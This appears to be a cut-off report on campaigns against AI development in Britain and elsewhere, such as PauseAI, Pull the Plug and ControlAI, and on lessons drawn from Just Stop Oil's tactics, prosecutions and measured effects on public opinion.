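# Public campaigns against AI development: how they organise, how they protest and what they take from earlier movements

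## The campaigns, their aims and the terms for describing them

Campaigns against AI development are public efforts to stop, slow or redirect the building of artificial intelligence. They took shape in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. By December 2026 they ranged from an international network that wants a treaty on the most powerful systems to a residents' group fighting one planning application in Devon. Some campaigners fear that a future system will escape human control and kill everyone. Others say that AI companies have copied their work without payment, that a few American firms should not decide how everyone else lives, or that a data centre will drain the local water supply. London has become one of the main centres, and the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta there are close enough for one march to pass all three.

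### The 2023 open letter and what came after it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter to every AI laboratory. The signatories asked for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released a week earlier. Their reasons included machine-made propaganda, lost jobs and a society-wide loss of control. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was vague. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy, so that a pause could apply above some threshold.

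Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned since the early 2000s that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of existing systems, and others objected that the signatories had promoted a science-fiction scenario over problems already present. No pause followed, and a year later the institute noted that companies were investing heavily in infrastructure for even larger models.

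The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in May 2023 and took its central idea from the letter, according to *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, published in November 2025 by the AI policy newsletter Transformer. PauseAI supporters held coordinated protests in several countries on 21 October 2023, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), and in November they gathered outside the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Stop AI, a more confrontational American group, formed in 2024. In September 2025 three people went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. Pull the Plug, a British campaign for democratic control of AI, launched the following winter.

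On 28 February 2026 more than 300 people marched through London from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta, according to a PauseAI press release (2026). A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) put the crowd in the thousands, but 300 is the safer figure because organisers seldom undercount their own marches. In September tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI UK within days, as Foot reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026). Nearly 1,000 people joined its march to Downing Street on 21 November, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, an article in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. On 5 December hundreds followed Pull the Plug through central London, according to Royle's *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026) in the Socialist Worker, which openly sided with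 the marchers.

### Three families of concern

PauseAI campaigns out of fear that humans will lose control of AI. Its *Core Positions*, a list of claims that every national chapter must adopt, bases this argument on two estimates. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably arrive within a decade, because progress will continue unless regulators intervene. AGI here means a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. The second is that alignment, the problem of keeping such a system consistent with human values, will very likely take longer to solve. If both estimates are right, companies will build a system they cannot control, which PauseAI regards as a threat to human existence. Someone who thinks alignment is easier or AGI is further off has much less reason to want a halt.

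PauseAI's *FAQ* collects estimates of the probability that AI leads to very bad outcomes, such as extinction. AI safety researchers' estimates range from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%. Among AI researchers in general, the mean is about 14% and the median 5%. PauseAI concedes that selection may distort both sets of estimates, since people who expect disaster go into safety work and people who expect benefits go into building AI. The estimates vary so widely that the average means little, but even the 5% median is much higher than the risk most people would accept on a flight.

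Campaigners with this fear demand a pause in developing more powerful frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) until developers can prove it safe and the public has democratic control of it. Almost all existing AI would stay legal. PauseAI wants an international treaty, because a country that stopped alone would leave its rivals free to carry on. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, set out the organisation's strategy in an essay, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They describe the pause as an instrument and would back a better one if it emerged. But they argue that a movement cannot rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options".

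A second, much more varied group of concerns is about present harms. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* lists misinformation, surveillance, the copying of creative work to train language models, pressure on public services and damage to the environment. The campaign holds that these harms fall disproportionately on women, racialised people and trans people. Trade unions add jobs and working conditions. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), a running log by researchers who clearly sympathise with the protesters, includes a strike of 15,000 New York nurses in January and February 2026 in which AI was one of the issues. The nurses appeared to have won AI safeguards in their contracts for the first time.

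The campaigns make different demands. Artists want copyright law to protect them, unions want contract clauses, and Pull the Plug wants a new procedure for making decisions about AI. In its *About Us*, the group calls on the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and to carry out whatever they decide. A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Ireland convened one that recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters did so in a 2018 referendum. The Irish assembly could only advise, whereas Pull the Plug wants binding decisions, which would take far more authority from Parliament.

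Unlike a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lottery and may have no interest in AI, a people's assembly is an open meeting in which whoever turns up discusses an issue in small groups. Pull the Plug scheduled one for the end of its December march, to talk over the results of what it called the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI. A meeting at the end of a protest march draws protesters, so its conclusions can't be taken as the public's, though they may be useful for deciding what to do next.

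The third family of campaigns consists of local opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs. These need land, electricity and often water, and the people who live nearby notice first. Royle found that 35 people had come by coach from north Devon to the December march to oppose a data centre near the town of Great Torrington. One of them, a farmer, was worried about water after a year of drought. Another group was fighting a data centre planned for the old Truman Brewery site in east London. Such groups usually demand that the planning authority refuse permission. Campaigners elsewhere have gone further: the Contentious Politics of AI Network noted a petition for a ban in Ohio and a proposal by the American senator Bernie Sanders to pause data centre construction.

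Fournes thought these concerns belonged together. In a speech outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in February 2026, quoted in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, he said that the crowd did not agree on everything, but "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." PauseAI's chapters argue that bias, disinformation and job losses are real and that faster AI development makes them worse. The Future of Life Institute had already answered objections like Gebru's by denying that work on present dangers and work on future ones are mutually exclusive.

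That is enough to organise a march around, but it is a weaker basis for a programme, because meeting one demand would not necessarily meet the others. A ban on training larger models would not pay an illustrator whose pictures are already in a training set, and it would not necessarily stop a data centre that runs existing models. A citizens' assembly that was free to decide might hear the evidence and vote to let the companies continue.

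### The label "anti-AI"

Journalists and sympathisers often call all these campaigns "anti-AI". The Contentious Politics of AI Network used the term for the February march, which PauseAI had described in a press release as the largest protest focused specifically on AI.

PauseAI strongly dislikes the label. When Transformer published its guide to the protest groups, commenters objected, and one pleaded that PauseAI is "anti-AGI", which is completely different. Transformer updated the piece to make clear that not all the groups opposed every form of AI. PauseAI says that most of its members are techno-optimists, many of whom work in AI development, and that they oppose the race to build more powerful general systems. PauseAI also has a strategic reason to avoid the label. Da Rui and Fournes list "Luddite-coding", meaning that the public comes to see PauseAI as hostile to technology, among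 the ways their movement could fail, and they expect that this reputation would take a long time to repair.

Keeping a campaign to its stated aim is difficult. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the forum LessWrong under a copy of the same essay, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, called the risk of becoming "an anti-AI vehicle" a real one. The director estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. This is one volunteer's guess about one country, but it suggests that members' concerns may differ quite a lot from the official message.

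The founders of Pull the Plug, the group whose name most suggests the label, also say they are neither against technology nor anti-AI. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer made the same point about the placards in February. Because the two main British protest groups both reject the term, the rest of this report uses "anti-AI" only where a speaker or writer has used it. It uses "campaigns against AI development" and "AI protest" for the whole field, including people who use AI every day but object to who controls it.

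### Who marches and who lobbies

PauseAI and Pull the Plug hold marches and rallies. Stop AI uses direct action, which is protest that itself obstructs the activity it opposes or forces people to pay attention. Its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and gone to trial for it. Direct action is often part of civil resistance, which is organised, non-violent pressure outside normal politics that may include deliberately breaking the law. The British climate group Just Stop Oil made that approach familiar in London.

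ControlAI campaigns through advertising, opinion polls and lobbying rather than demonstrations. It once hired a blimp to fly over the AI Safety Summit. The group began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI company run by Connor Leahy, and Transformer judged it the most professional of the activist groups. In a 2023 survey it ran with the pollster YouGov, 60% of British respondents backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans and 74% thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities. ControlAI had an interest in getting those answers, and people who agree with a survey statement may not be willing to act on it. The group's main achievement up to late 2025 was persuading MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on the extinction risk from AI. In the following months Andrea Miotti spoke for it before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons.

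ControlAI does not hold street protests, but it is no less confrontational than the groups that do. Its published plan includes more than 500 words attacking Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving also funds the newsletter Transformer, which disclosed the funding.

Da Rui and Fournes explain this division of labour with a scheme from Bill Moyer, an American movement strategist, who argued that lasting movements need four roles. Citizens make a concern respectable, and the essay gives this role to scientists such as Bengio and people who explain the subject to the public. Reformers work inside institutions, as ControlAI does. Rebels force the issue from the margins. PauseAI claims the fourth role, the change agent, which organises ordinary people into a constituency that politicians can see and count. On this view, its marches show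 how large and serious that constituency is. The essay is an appeal for money, and a scheme in which PauseAI alone fills a necessary role helps its case.

There is some evidence, however, that campaigns need public support. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI at a conference in Brussels that she agreed with its stance but needed more public support, so a briefing had not been enough. ControlAI's signatures show that lobbyists can win over legislators without mass protest, though signing a statement is much less risky for a politician than voting to restrain an industry. Da Rui and Fournes concede that governments reached a moratorium on human cloning with no strong constituency behind it, but reply that the money and rivalry driving AI are far stronger, which seems right.

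### Terms from the study of protest

A social movement is a sustained public effort by loosely linked people and groups to bring about or prevent a change. In the British campaign for women's suffrage, for example, separate societies petitioned, marched and broke windows over several decades, and often disagreed about which of these to do. The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued that movements impress the authorities by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Strength in one of these can partly make up for weakness in another, as when three hunger strikers show strong commitment despite being few.

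In the 1970s Tilly also introduced the idea of a protest repertoire, the set of protest forms that a movement knows and uses. In eighteenth-century Britain angry crowds seized grain and pulled down houses, but by the 1830s people were more likely to hold public meetings and send petitions. People protest in ways they have seen others use, although many other ways are possible.

Diffusion is the spread of a protest form or way of organising from one movement to another, through shared people, training or imitation. James Lawson, an American minister, studied Gandhi's methods in India and then taught them to the Nashville students who sat in at segregated lunch counters in 1960. That case is easy to trace because Lawson links the two movements. Resemblance alone is weaker evidence of diffusion, since two groups may develop the same tactic independently or copy it from a third group.

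James Jasper, another American sociologist, used the term moral shock for an event that alarms or outrages people enough to make them join a movement. In 1995 he and Jane Poulsen found that disturbing images of laboratory animals had drawn people into animal rights groups in which they knew nobody. People more often join through friends. Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 drive to register black voters in Mississippi, compared applicants who went with applicants who withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause, but they differed mainly in that those who went had more ties to other participants and more experience of organising. PauseAI builds on McAdam's finding by recruiting through volunteers' acquaintances, but its leaders also expect a sudden event to make many strangers want to join at once, and they want an organisation in place before that happens.

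The last term comes from Herbert Haines, who in the 1980s studied how American civil rights groups had been funded. A radical flank effect is the way a movement's more extreme groups help or harm its moderate ones. Haines found that outside donations to moderate black organisations rose during the 1960s as militant ones became more prominent, which suggests that the militants made the moderates seem like acceptable partners. Extreme groups can also harm moderates if the public blames the whole movement for what a few have done. Da Rui and Fournes seem to expect both effects. They credit radical activists with widening the range of opinions that people will consider, but they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence, because they think the association could be catastrophic for PauseAI.

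## Just Stop Oil: its methods and the evidence on their effects

Just Stop Oil is a British climate group that appeared in February 2022 and spent three years blocking roads, interrupting sport and throwing soup and orange powder at famous objects. It is the nearest British precedent for the AI protests. Like them, it began with few people, concentrated on London and wanted the government to stop an industry from expanding. Researchers have also had time to study it, so the evidence goes beyond what its supporters and critics claim.

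### One demand and a loose structure

Just Stop Oil grew out of Extinction Rebellion, the mass climate movement that blocked streets in central London in 2018 and 2019. Extinction Rebellion had thousands of supporters but no settled way of making decisions. Crane's critical history from the socialist left, *Just Stop Oil’s record is complicated*, describes a meeting at which most activists disliked a plan to block a London light railway. A determined minority went ahead anyway, leaving everyone else to defend the action or apologise for it.

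In autumn 2021, supporters of an offshoot, Insulate Britain, sat down on motorways with a single, narrower demand, that the government insulate people's homes. The group admitted defeat in February 2022. Crane attributes its failure to politicians and newspapers discussing the disruption and ignoring the demand. Just Stop Oil launched the same month with a similar approach.

Just Stop Oil's one demand was that the government "immediately halt all future licensing and consents" for fossil fuel production in the UK, as worded in its press release *Christmas present to the UK*. Ministers could grant this without a spending programme, and anyone could check whether they had. Supporters thought that such a modest request would make up for the offence their tactics caused. "They'll hate the messenger, but they'll get the message," one told Sam Light, who interviewed 12 supporters for a master's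 thesis. The interviews appear in Waging Nonviolence's *The method behind Just Stop Oil’s madness* (2023).

Accounts of how the group ran itself conflict. The Week's *Why Just Stop Oil finally stopped* quotes one activist who described "autonomous blocs with shared resources" and no formal leadership. Such blocs can plan their own actions, and the police cannot end a campaign by arresting the members of one bloc. But in The New World's *Just Stop Oil*, Light described a top-down chain of command, with some members working more or less full time while the group paid their living expenses. Several were proud of this. Another said that organisers had treated activists as "numbers on a spreadsheet". Perhaps the blocs chose how to act while a small core set the strategy and held the money. Some of that money came from the Climate Emergency Fund, an American non-profit backed by the oil heiress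 Aileen Getty.

The informality had serious consequences. According to Crane, an insider emailed tens of thousands of supporters in September 2025 to allege that staff had covered up sexual assaults by at least five men. Just Stop Oil responded that its "culture of radical trust" had been inadequate and that a culture of silence had protected the abusers.

### From oil terminals to slow marches

Roger Hallam, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion and then Just Stop Oil, devised the group's first plan, which was to cut off Britain's petrol supply. A protest coordinator told Light that 12 terminals handled 80% of the country's petroleum, so 3,000 people could hold them for three weeks and force the government to respond. Organisers expected the problem to reach the energy minister within eight hours. The plan hardly depended on public opinion. The group modelled it on the action of lorry drivers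 who had nearly emptied Britain's petrol stations in 2000.

In April 2022 Just Stop Oil supporters blockaded ten oil sites, climbed onto tankers and locked themselves to them. Ministers did not give way. One activist estimated that the group could mobilise "upwards of 1,000" people, about a third of the number the plan needed. Oil companies soon obtained injunctions that made returning to the terminals much riskier. Members complained that few people had noticed the blockades. *Shoving from all sides*, in the London Review of Books, includes one contributor's admission of having sneered at the group for not targeting oil infrastructure, unaware that it had been blockading terminals for months.

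So the group turned to the public. In October 2022 supporters blocked London roads and bridges day after day, and on 14 October two of them threw tomato soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* at the National Gallery. Glass protected the painting, but the frame was damaged. "We're doing these actions to get media attention," one of the activists says in *Why are Gen Z activists throwing soup on a famous painting?* (Botros, 2022). A woman Light interviewed had locked herself to an oil tanker for 36 hours and stood in Parliament Square for three days with 60,000 people, but saw no effect from either. Her best friend's soup protest, by contrast, had kept the group in the news for months.

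A senior member of Just Stop Oil told Waging Nonviolence that editors wanted a confrontation between protesters and the public, and that 50 young people sitting on tankers did not provide one. Protests on snooker tables, rugby pitches and Wimbledon's courts did. In late 2023 two supporters attacked the glass over a Velázquez nude that the suffragette Mary Richardson had slashed in 1914. They were openly imitating an earlier movement by choosing a painting that already had a place in the history of protest.

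Arrests served to show commitment, in Tilly's terms, rather than to attract publicity. A person who risks a criminal record is presumably serious about the cause. Hallam's early strategy also relied on mass arrests to overwhelm the police and courts. By May 2023 the group had counted more than 2,100 arrests and 138 people who had spent time in prison, according to the Morning Star. The final number of arrests passed 3,000.

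This was very hard on members. One told Light that it was "not OK to say 'I don't want to go to prison'", and others described burnout and guilt about skipping an action. The group took up slow marches in 2023, partly to protect members. Supporters walked slowly along a road and held up the traffic behind them, but they were much less likely to be arrested than if they sat down or glued themselves to the tarmac. The group's stated policy was to let through any emergency vehicle with its blue lights and siren on.

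### The legal cost

Parliament changed the law twice while these campaigns were running. The Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022 turned public nuisance, an old common-law offence, into a statutory one with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. It covers anyone who intentionally or recklessly causes "serious harm" to the public or creates a risk of it. Serious harm includes "serious annoyance or serious inconvenience" (Garden Court Chambers, *Six Just Stop Oil protestors found not guilty*), which most effective roadblocks cause. The Public Order Act 2023 then created offences of tunnelling, interfering with national infrastructure and "locking on", which means attaching oneself to something so that the police cannot easily clear the way.

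The longest sentences were passed under the earlier law. Between 7 and 10 November 2022, police arrested 45 people who had climbed, or tried to climb, gantries over the M25, London's orbital motorway. In July 2024 a judge sentenced Hallam to five years in prison, and four others to four years each, for planning the protest. These were the longest terms a British court had imposed for non-violent protest, according to AEJ UK's *Just Stop Oil stops?* (2025).

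Sixteen people appealed in four cases, all arising from protests between August and November 2022. The table is based on the Court of Appeal's *R v Hallam and Others Press Summary* (2025).

| Case | What the defendants did | Original sentences | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| M25 conspiracy | Planned the gantry protest | Hallam 5 years; four others 4 years each | Hallam 4 years; two people 3 years; two people 30 months |
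| M25 gantries | Climbed the gantries | Five people, 20 to 24 months | One sentence cut from 20 to 18 months |
| Thurrock tunnels | Occupied tunnels under roads to an oil terminal | Four people, 15 to 36 months | No change |
| *Sunflowers* | Threw the soup | 24 and 20 months | No change |

The judges cut six of the 16 sentences. They held that a conscientious motive counts towards a lower sentence because it affects how blameworthy a protester is, but that someone who acts from conscience can still be highly culpable. The rights to free expression and peaceful assembly still applied, although trespass and criminal damage had weakened them considerably. The appeal judges thought the sentences in the conspiracy case were "manifestly excessive" because the trial judge had failed to take account of motive, according to Landmark Chambers' *Court Reduces “Manifestly Excessive” Sentences for Just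 Stop Oil M25 Conspirators*.

In a commentary on the case, Ni Chearnaigh (2026) draws out the principle that the more disproportionate an offence is, the less a good motive helps the offender. A group that measures success by the scale of disruption therefore weakens its own best argument for a lighter sentence. Eleven of the appellants sought permission to appeal to the UK Supreme Court, but the justices refused because they saw no arguable point of law (*R v Hallam and others*, 2025).

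Some prosecutions ended differently, so a new recruit could not have confidently predicted the penalty. A jury acquitted six supporters of conspiring to cause a public nuisance on the M25, and two later gantry climbers received suspended sentences of 19 months with 200 hours of unpaid work. Index on Censorship's *Just Stop Oil climate protests feel the chill* (2025) reports that Ella Ward spent ten months in jail awaiting sentence for a planned protest at Manchester Airport and then received 18 months, while others in the case received up to 30 months.

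The restrictions on protest have continued to grow. The civil liberties group Liberty warned that newer measures, including a ban on "cumulative disruption", were silencing climate campaigners (Mortimer, 2026, *Where Are the Climate Protests?*). The same rules apply to the AI groups because the law covers protests for any cause.

### A victory and a return

Just Stop Oil first declared victory in July 2024, just after Labour took office on a manifesto that promised no licences for new oil and gas fields. In *Just Stop Oil Has Declared Victory. What Now?*, Hames (2024) noted that the news might surprise activists who were in prison for the cause. The group kept going with a wider demand, a treaty to end fossil fuel extraction by 2030, and supporters planned to disrupt airports that summer to press for it.

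On 27 March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced that it would be "hanging up the hi-vis" and ending direct action after a last gathering in Parliament Square in April. It would continue its work for supporters in court and in prison. In the statement, which The Canary's *Just Stop Oil* (2025) printed in full, the group called itself one of the most successful civil resistance campaigns in recent history and said it had kept more than 4.4 billion barrels of oil in the ground.

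The government strongly denied any link between its policy and the protests. Crane also doubts the victory, arguing that Britain was under international pressure not to issue the licences and that much of the oil might never have been profitable to extract. The figure of 4.4 billion barrels is therefore very generous. Hallam himself, from prison, had called the group's impact "marginal". Crane thinks the group would probably have collapsed anyway, because by mid-2024 it was running out of people willing to go to prison. Just Stop Oil denied that prison was the reason it stopped.

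Just Stop Oil returned to protest on 2 September 2026, after a gap of seventeen months. About 60 people blocked the road outside Parliament during Andy Burnham's first Prime Minister's Questions because he had raised the possibility of more drilling in the North Sea. Some glued themselves down and left one lane clear for emergency vehicles, according to Huck's *Just Stop Oil holds first protest in 17 months*. Police began making arrests within half an hour, and a headline on NewsNow's *Just Stop Oil News* put the total at 47. The group's original demand had been easy for a government to grant and, for the same reason, easy to reconsider. The protesters now wanted the government to reject all further oil and gas developments and support a fossil fuel treaty.

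### Whether the protests backfired

Critics have long called Just Stop Oil counterproductive, usually without saying what it had damaged. In *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, published in *npj Climate Action*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) distinguished four versions of the charge. Protest might turn public opinion against the demand or against the movement, and it might turn government policy against either one. They applied these distinctions to Britain's net zero policies, climate activism and the policing of protest.

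Researchers counted every mention of Just Stop Oil in British newspapers from March 2022 to March 2025 and hand-coded 60 articles from April 2022 and June 2023 to see whom reporters quoted. They also collected YouGov polls, commissioned their own poll in 2023 and asked a separate online sample of 250 people what the group wanted.

Just Stop Oil drew more coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion over the period. It received more than Extinction Rebellion even in April 2023, when Extinction Rebellion held a march at least a hundred times larger than any Just Stop Oil protest. But newspapers most often filed the stories under civil unrest, then crime, and filed nearly as many under tennis as under climate change. The *Daily Mail*, which mentioned the group more than any other paper, used the word "eco-zealots" in about a third of its articles on it.

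In the online sample, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 people out of 250, or 7%, could describe its demand accurately. An answer counted as accurate only if it specified an end to new fossil fuel production rather than an immediate end to all fossil fuel use, a distinction that the group's name does not convey. This result counts against the theory that people would hate the protesters but still understand their message.

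The stunts look even worse when coverage is compared over time, because they reached a much larger audience than the earlier blockades but mostly without conveying the group's argument. In April 2022, during the terminal blockades that members remembered as a media failure, 19 of the 27 *Guardian* articles mentioning the group stated its demand clearly. In June 2023, only 2 of 34 did, and reporters quoted activists about half as often.

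There is some evidence that the protests pushed oil licensing up the agenda. Articles on licensing rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, shortly after a rise in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Davis had earlier found a similar pattern for Insulate Britain and home insulation, which counts against Crane's view that the group's protests had drawn attention away from the issue. However, the Conservatives and Labour were fighting over North Sea licences that summer, and this alone could explain much of the coverage. Berglund and colleagues accept that the correlation doesn't prove the protests caused the increase.

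The researchers found no lasting damage to public support for the cause. Concern about climate change stayed high, with 82% calling it an important issue in their 2023 survey, though only 16% viewed Just Stop Oil favourably. Support for banning new oil and gas licences fell for a time. In May 2023 more people supported a ban than opposed it, but by the end of July 42% thought the government was right to issue licences and 27% thought it was wrong. By February 2025 supporters of a ban were ahead again. Because the dip came mostly from Conservative voters, the researchers attribute it to the government's arguments about energy security after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

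That explanation is plausible, but it understates the group's responsibility. Grant Shapps, the energy secretary, was calling Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" at the time. Even voters who could not have described the group's demand could take from this that disliking Just Stop Oil was a reason to favour licences. A study without a comparison group can't show whether ministers would have persuaded as many people without such an unpopular opponent.

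Just Stop Oil's effect on protest law is harder to judge. In February 2022, before the group existed, 63% of the public already backed provisions for tougher rules in the bill that became the 2022 Act. Ministers then cited the group to justify further restrictions, and police used the new powers mainly against it. In the 2023 survey, only 29% chose prison for non-violent road-blocking when the question named nobody, but in a 2024 poll a majority approved of the Just Stop Oil sentences. The researchers conclude that the group may have been "somewhat" counterproductive here, but object that it would be unfair to blame people for their own repression. Even if such blame is unfair, a campaign planning its next action needs to know whether protests like these lead to tougher laws.

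They concluded overall that Just Stop Oil had been "neither effective nor counterproductive" on opinion about climate change and oil licences. They also counted Labour's continuing ban on new licences as evidence that the group had not damaged policy. Burnham's comments that autumn weakened this part of the case, though nothing suggests that dislike of the protesters prompted his comments.

### What happened to the moderates

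The same study did not settle whether radicals had helped groups such as Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab, a non-profit that researches protest, had tested this during the M25 blockade of November 2022. It had YouGov survey the same 1,415 people before and after the week of disruption. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth and identified with it more. Associations this strong would rarely appear by chance if there were no connection (p = 0.004 and 0.007). *Nature Sustainability* published the research in 2024.

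Questioning the same people twice is a strength, because the researchers could compare each person's later answers with their earlier ones. But they could not control who heard about the blockade. A UN climate conference opened in Egypt that week, and someone who began following climate news then might have warmed to Friends of the Earth and noticed Just Stop Oil at the same time. A p-value also doesn't measure the size of an effect, and Berglund and colleagues describe the support from real events as very small. Laboratory experiments, where researchers do control what people read, have also found that a radical group can make a moderate one more attractive. Other experiments have found that extreme tactics reduce support for a movement, so radical groups may lose popularity while moderate ones gain it.

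Campaigners have overstated this result. One of Light's interviewees believed that the M25 protests had led people to join Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, but the survey measured sympathy, not membership. Support for an organisation's policies did not rise along with sympathy for it, and in some cases fell, according to Prospect's *Ex-Extinction Rebellion spokesperson* (2024). An earlier set of surveys around the April 2022 protests, in Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss*, had found no loss of support for climate policies. The protests seem to have helped moderate groups slightly and done little to help or harm their policies.

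### Read's objection and the group's reply

Rupert Read, a philosopher and former Extinction Rebellion spokesman, thinks the group did a superb job of making people aware of climate change. But he told Prospect in July 2024 that "there comes a point where disrupting the public is no longer productive", because it just annoys people. He thought campaigners already had the public's attention and now needed to use it to make progress. Read helps to run the Climate Majority Project, which tries to involve people who have felt alienated from environmentalism, such as farmers, insurers and conservatives.

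In The Journal's *We spoke to Just Stop Oil about why they're ending direct action* (April 2025), the group's spokesperson Mel Carrington said that supporters had received many more thank-yous and thumbs-ups than hostile reactions, but that the media showed only the violence against them. Carrington added that supporters were prepared to be uncomfortable at work and among friends to tell the truth. The first point is weak evidence of public support, since polls are a better guide to opinion than the gestures of passers-by. The second point is stronger, because a group can be disliked and still be useful. In February 2023, 78% of people polled by YouGov said disruptive protest hinders a cause, but nearly seven in ten of 120 experts surveyed that July thought disruptive tactics at least quite important to a movement's success.

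Read's argument about Just Stop Oil after 2022 is the stronger one. Most people were already worried about the climate, and further stunts made the group better known but didn't help the public understand what it wanted. But this argument depends on existing public awareness, which campaigners for a newer or less familiar cause can't count on. Carrington's own plans had also moved in Read's direction. The group would now concentrate on citizens' assemblies and a street movement "much more rooted in local communities".

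### Umbrella and the turn to assemblies

This change had begun in January 2024, when activists meeting in Birmingham set up a coordinating body called Umbrella. It brought together Just Stop Oil and three new projects, listed in The Week's *Youth Demand promises a 'revolution'*. One of them, Youth Demand, came out of Just Stop Oil's student wing and combined climate demands with opposition to arms sales to Israel, and later to all trade with it. Its supporters blocked a road for about ten minutes, left before the police arrived and then blocked another. Another project, Robin Hood, was to organise civil resistance over food poverty and housing.

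The fourth project, Assemble, worked on democratic reform. It stood or endorsed 27 independent candidates in the July 2024 general election, including Shockat Adam, who won Leicester South. Its larger aim was to replace the House of Lords with a House of the People, whose members would be chosen by lottery. Assemble was later involved in an AI protest.

Umbrella let activists keep their contacts and skills while campaigning on different issues. An organiser who had learned to recruit for an oil campaign could do the same for housing, and supporters who could not risk arrest could join another part of the network. In late 2025 people from this network launched Take Back Power, whose first action was to smear apple crumble on the glass protecting the crown jewels. They wanted a permanent House of the People with the power to tax extreme wealth. Crane thought this demand had the same weakness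 as earlier versions, because most working-class people care about what governments do for them and very little about how a chamber is chosen. But calling for an assembly suits a coalition that can't agree on a programme, because its members only have to agree on who should decide.

### Methods to look for in later campaigns

A later campaign can adopt one of these methods without the others. It also may not have learned the method from Just Stop Oil, since most of them are older. Just Stop Oil's own website cites the Freedom Riders, activists who rode segregated buses through the American South in 1961.

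- Single demand: the campaign asks for one decision that a government or company could take, and outsiders could tell whether it had.
- Disruption: supporters stop traffic, work or an event. A march along a route agreed with the police does not count, even if it delays some buses.
- Arrest: members expect to be arrested and offer this as proof of their commitment. Stop AI's blockades in San Francisco are the obvious case to compare.
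- Stunts: a few people create an image for the press, often using a famous object with no connection to the cause.
- Training: public talks bring in strangers, who then learn non-violent discipline before they act.
- Assemblies: campaigners demand a citizens' assembly, or hold people's assemblies of their own to recruit and plan. Some groups do both.

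## PauseAI UK: building a lawful protest organisation

PauseAI UK is the British chapter of PauseAI. It trains volunteers, lobbies politicians and holds marches, all within the law. It held its first protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in May 2023. Alistair Stewart organised it, and Joseph Miller turned up. "There were just the two of us," Miller told Foot in September 2026. Miller now directs the chapter and is studying for a doctorate at Oxford.

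The chapter now has staff, a board and several local groups. Much of what it has published about its growth was meant to persuade donors, so the figures are more useful than its conclusions.

### From a chat server to a federation

Joep Meindertsma was running a software company when he read *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and began to worry that AI could wipe out humanity. In May 2023 he put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. At first it was little more than a weekly call and a server on the chat platform Discord. About five people came to its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. A year later, supporters demonstrated in 13 countries ahead of an AI summit in Seoul.

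Most of the early volunteers had never campaigned. Typically one person in a country started handing out leaflets or writing to politicians, a few others joined, and the group held its own weekly calls. Some groups stopped when one or two people got busy or moved away. About 20 people shared the leadership of the central organisation, and decisions depended on which of them came to a meeting. At the end of 2025 PauseAI began replacing this shared leadership with a small paid team under Maxime Fournes. Meindertsma now sits on the board.

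PauseAI is now a federation. Its central body, PauseAI Global, is a Dutch foundation that dates from February 2024 and has charitable tax status, according to PauseAI. It runs the shared volunteer sign-up systems and gives small grants. PauseAI says national groups set their own strategy, lobby their own governments and typically have their own legal entity. They must adopt the common positions and code of conduct, which they can add to but not contradict. Each group uses the PauseAI name under a licence that Global can revoke.

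Extinction Rebellion had no such safeguard when a minority of its activists went ahead with the London railway protest. PauseAI Global could disown a chapter that did something similar, but it could not control members who left to act on their own.

It also has no authority over PauseAI US, a completely independent group founded by Holly Elmore that works with the other chapters only informally. PauseAI US campaigns for a global treaty as well as federal and state safeguards, and recruits volunteers to spend five to ten hours a week running local groups. When PauseAI Global appealed for money in 2026, one commenter objected that nobody could judge it without knowing what the American group had done. A staff member promised a fuller account later but did not want to blur the line between the two organisations. Most people will probably not distinguish between them anyway, so each group's reputation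 depends partly on people it cannot control.

### How PauseAI UK recruits

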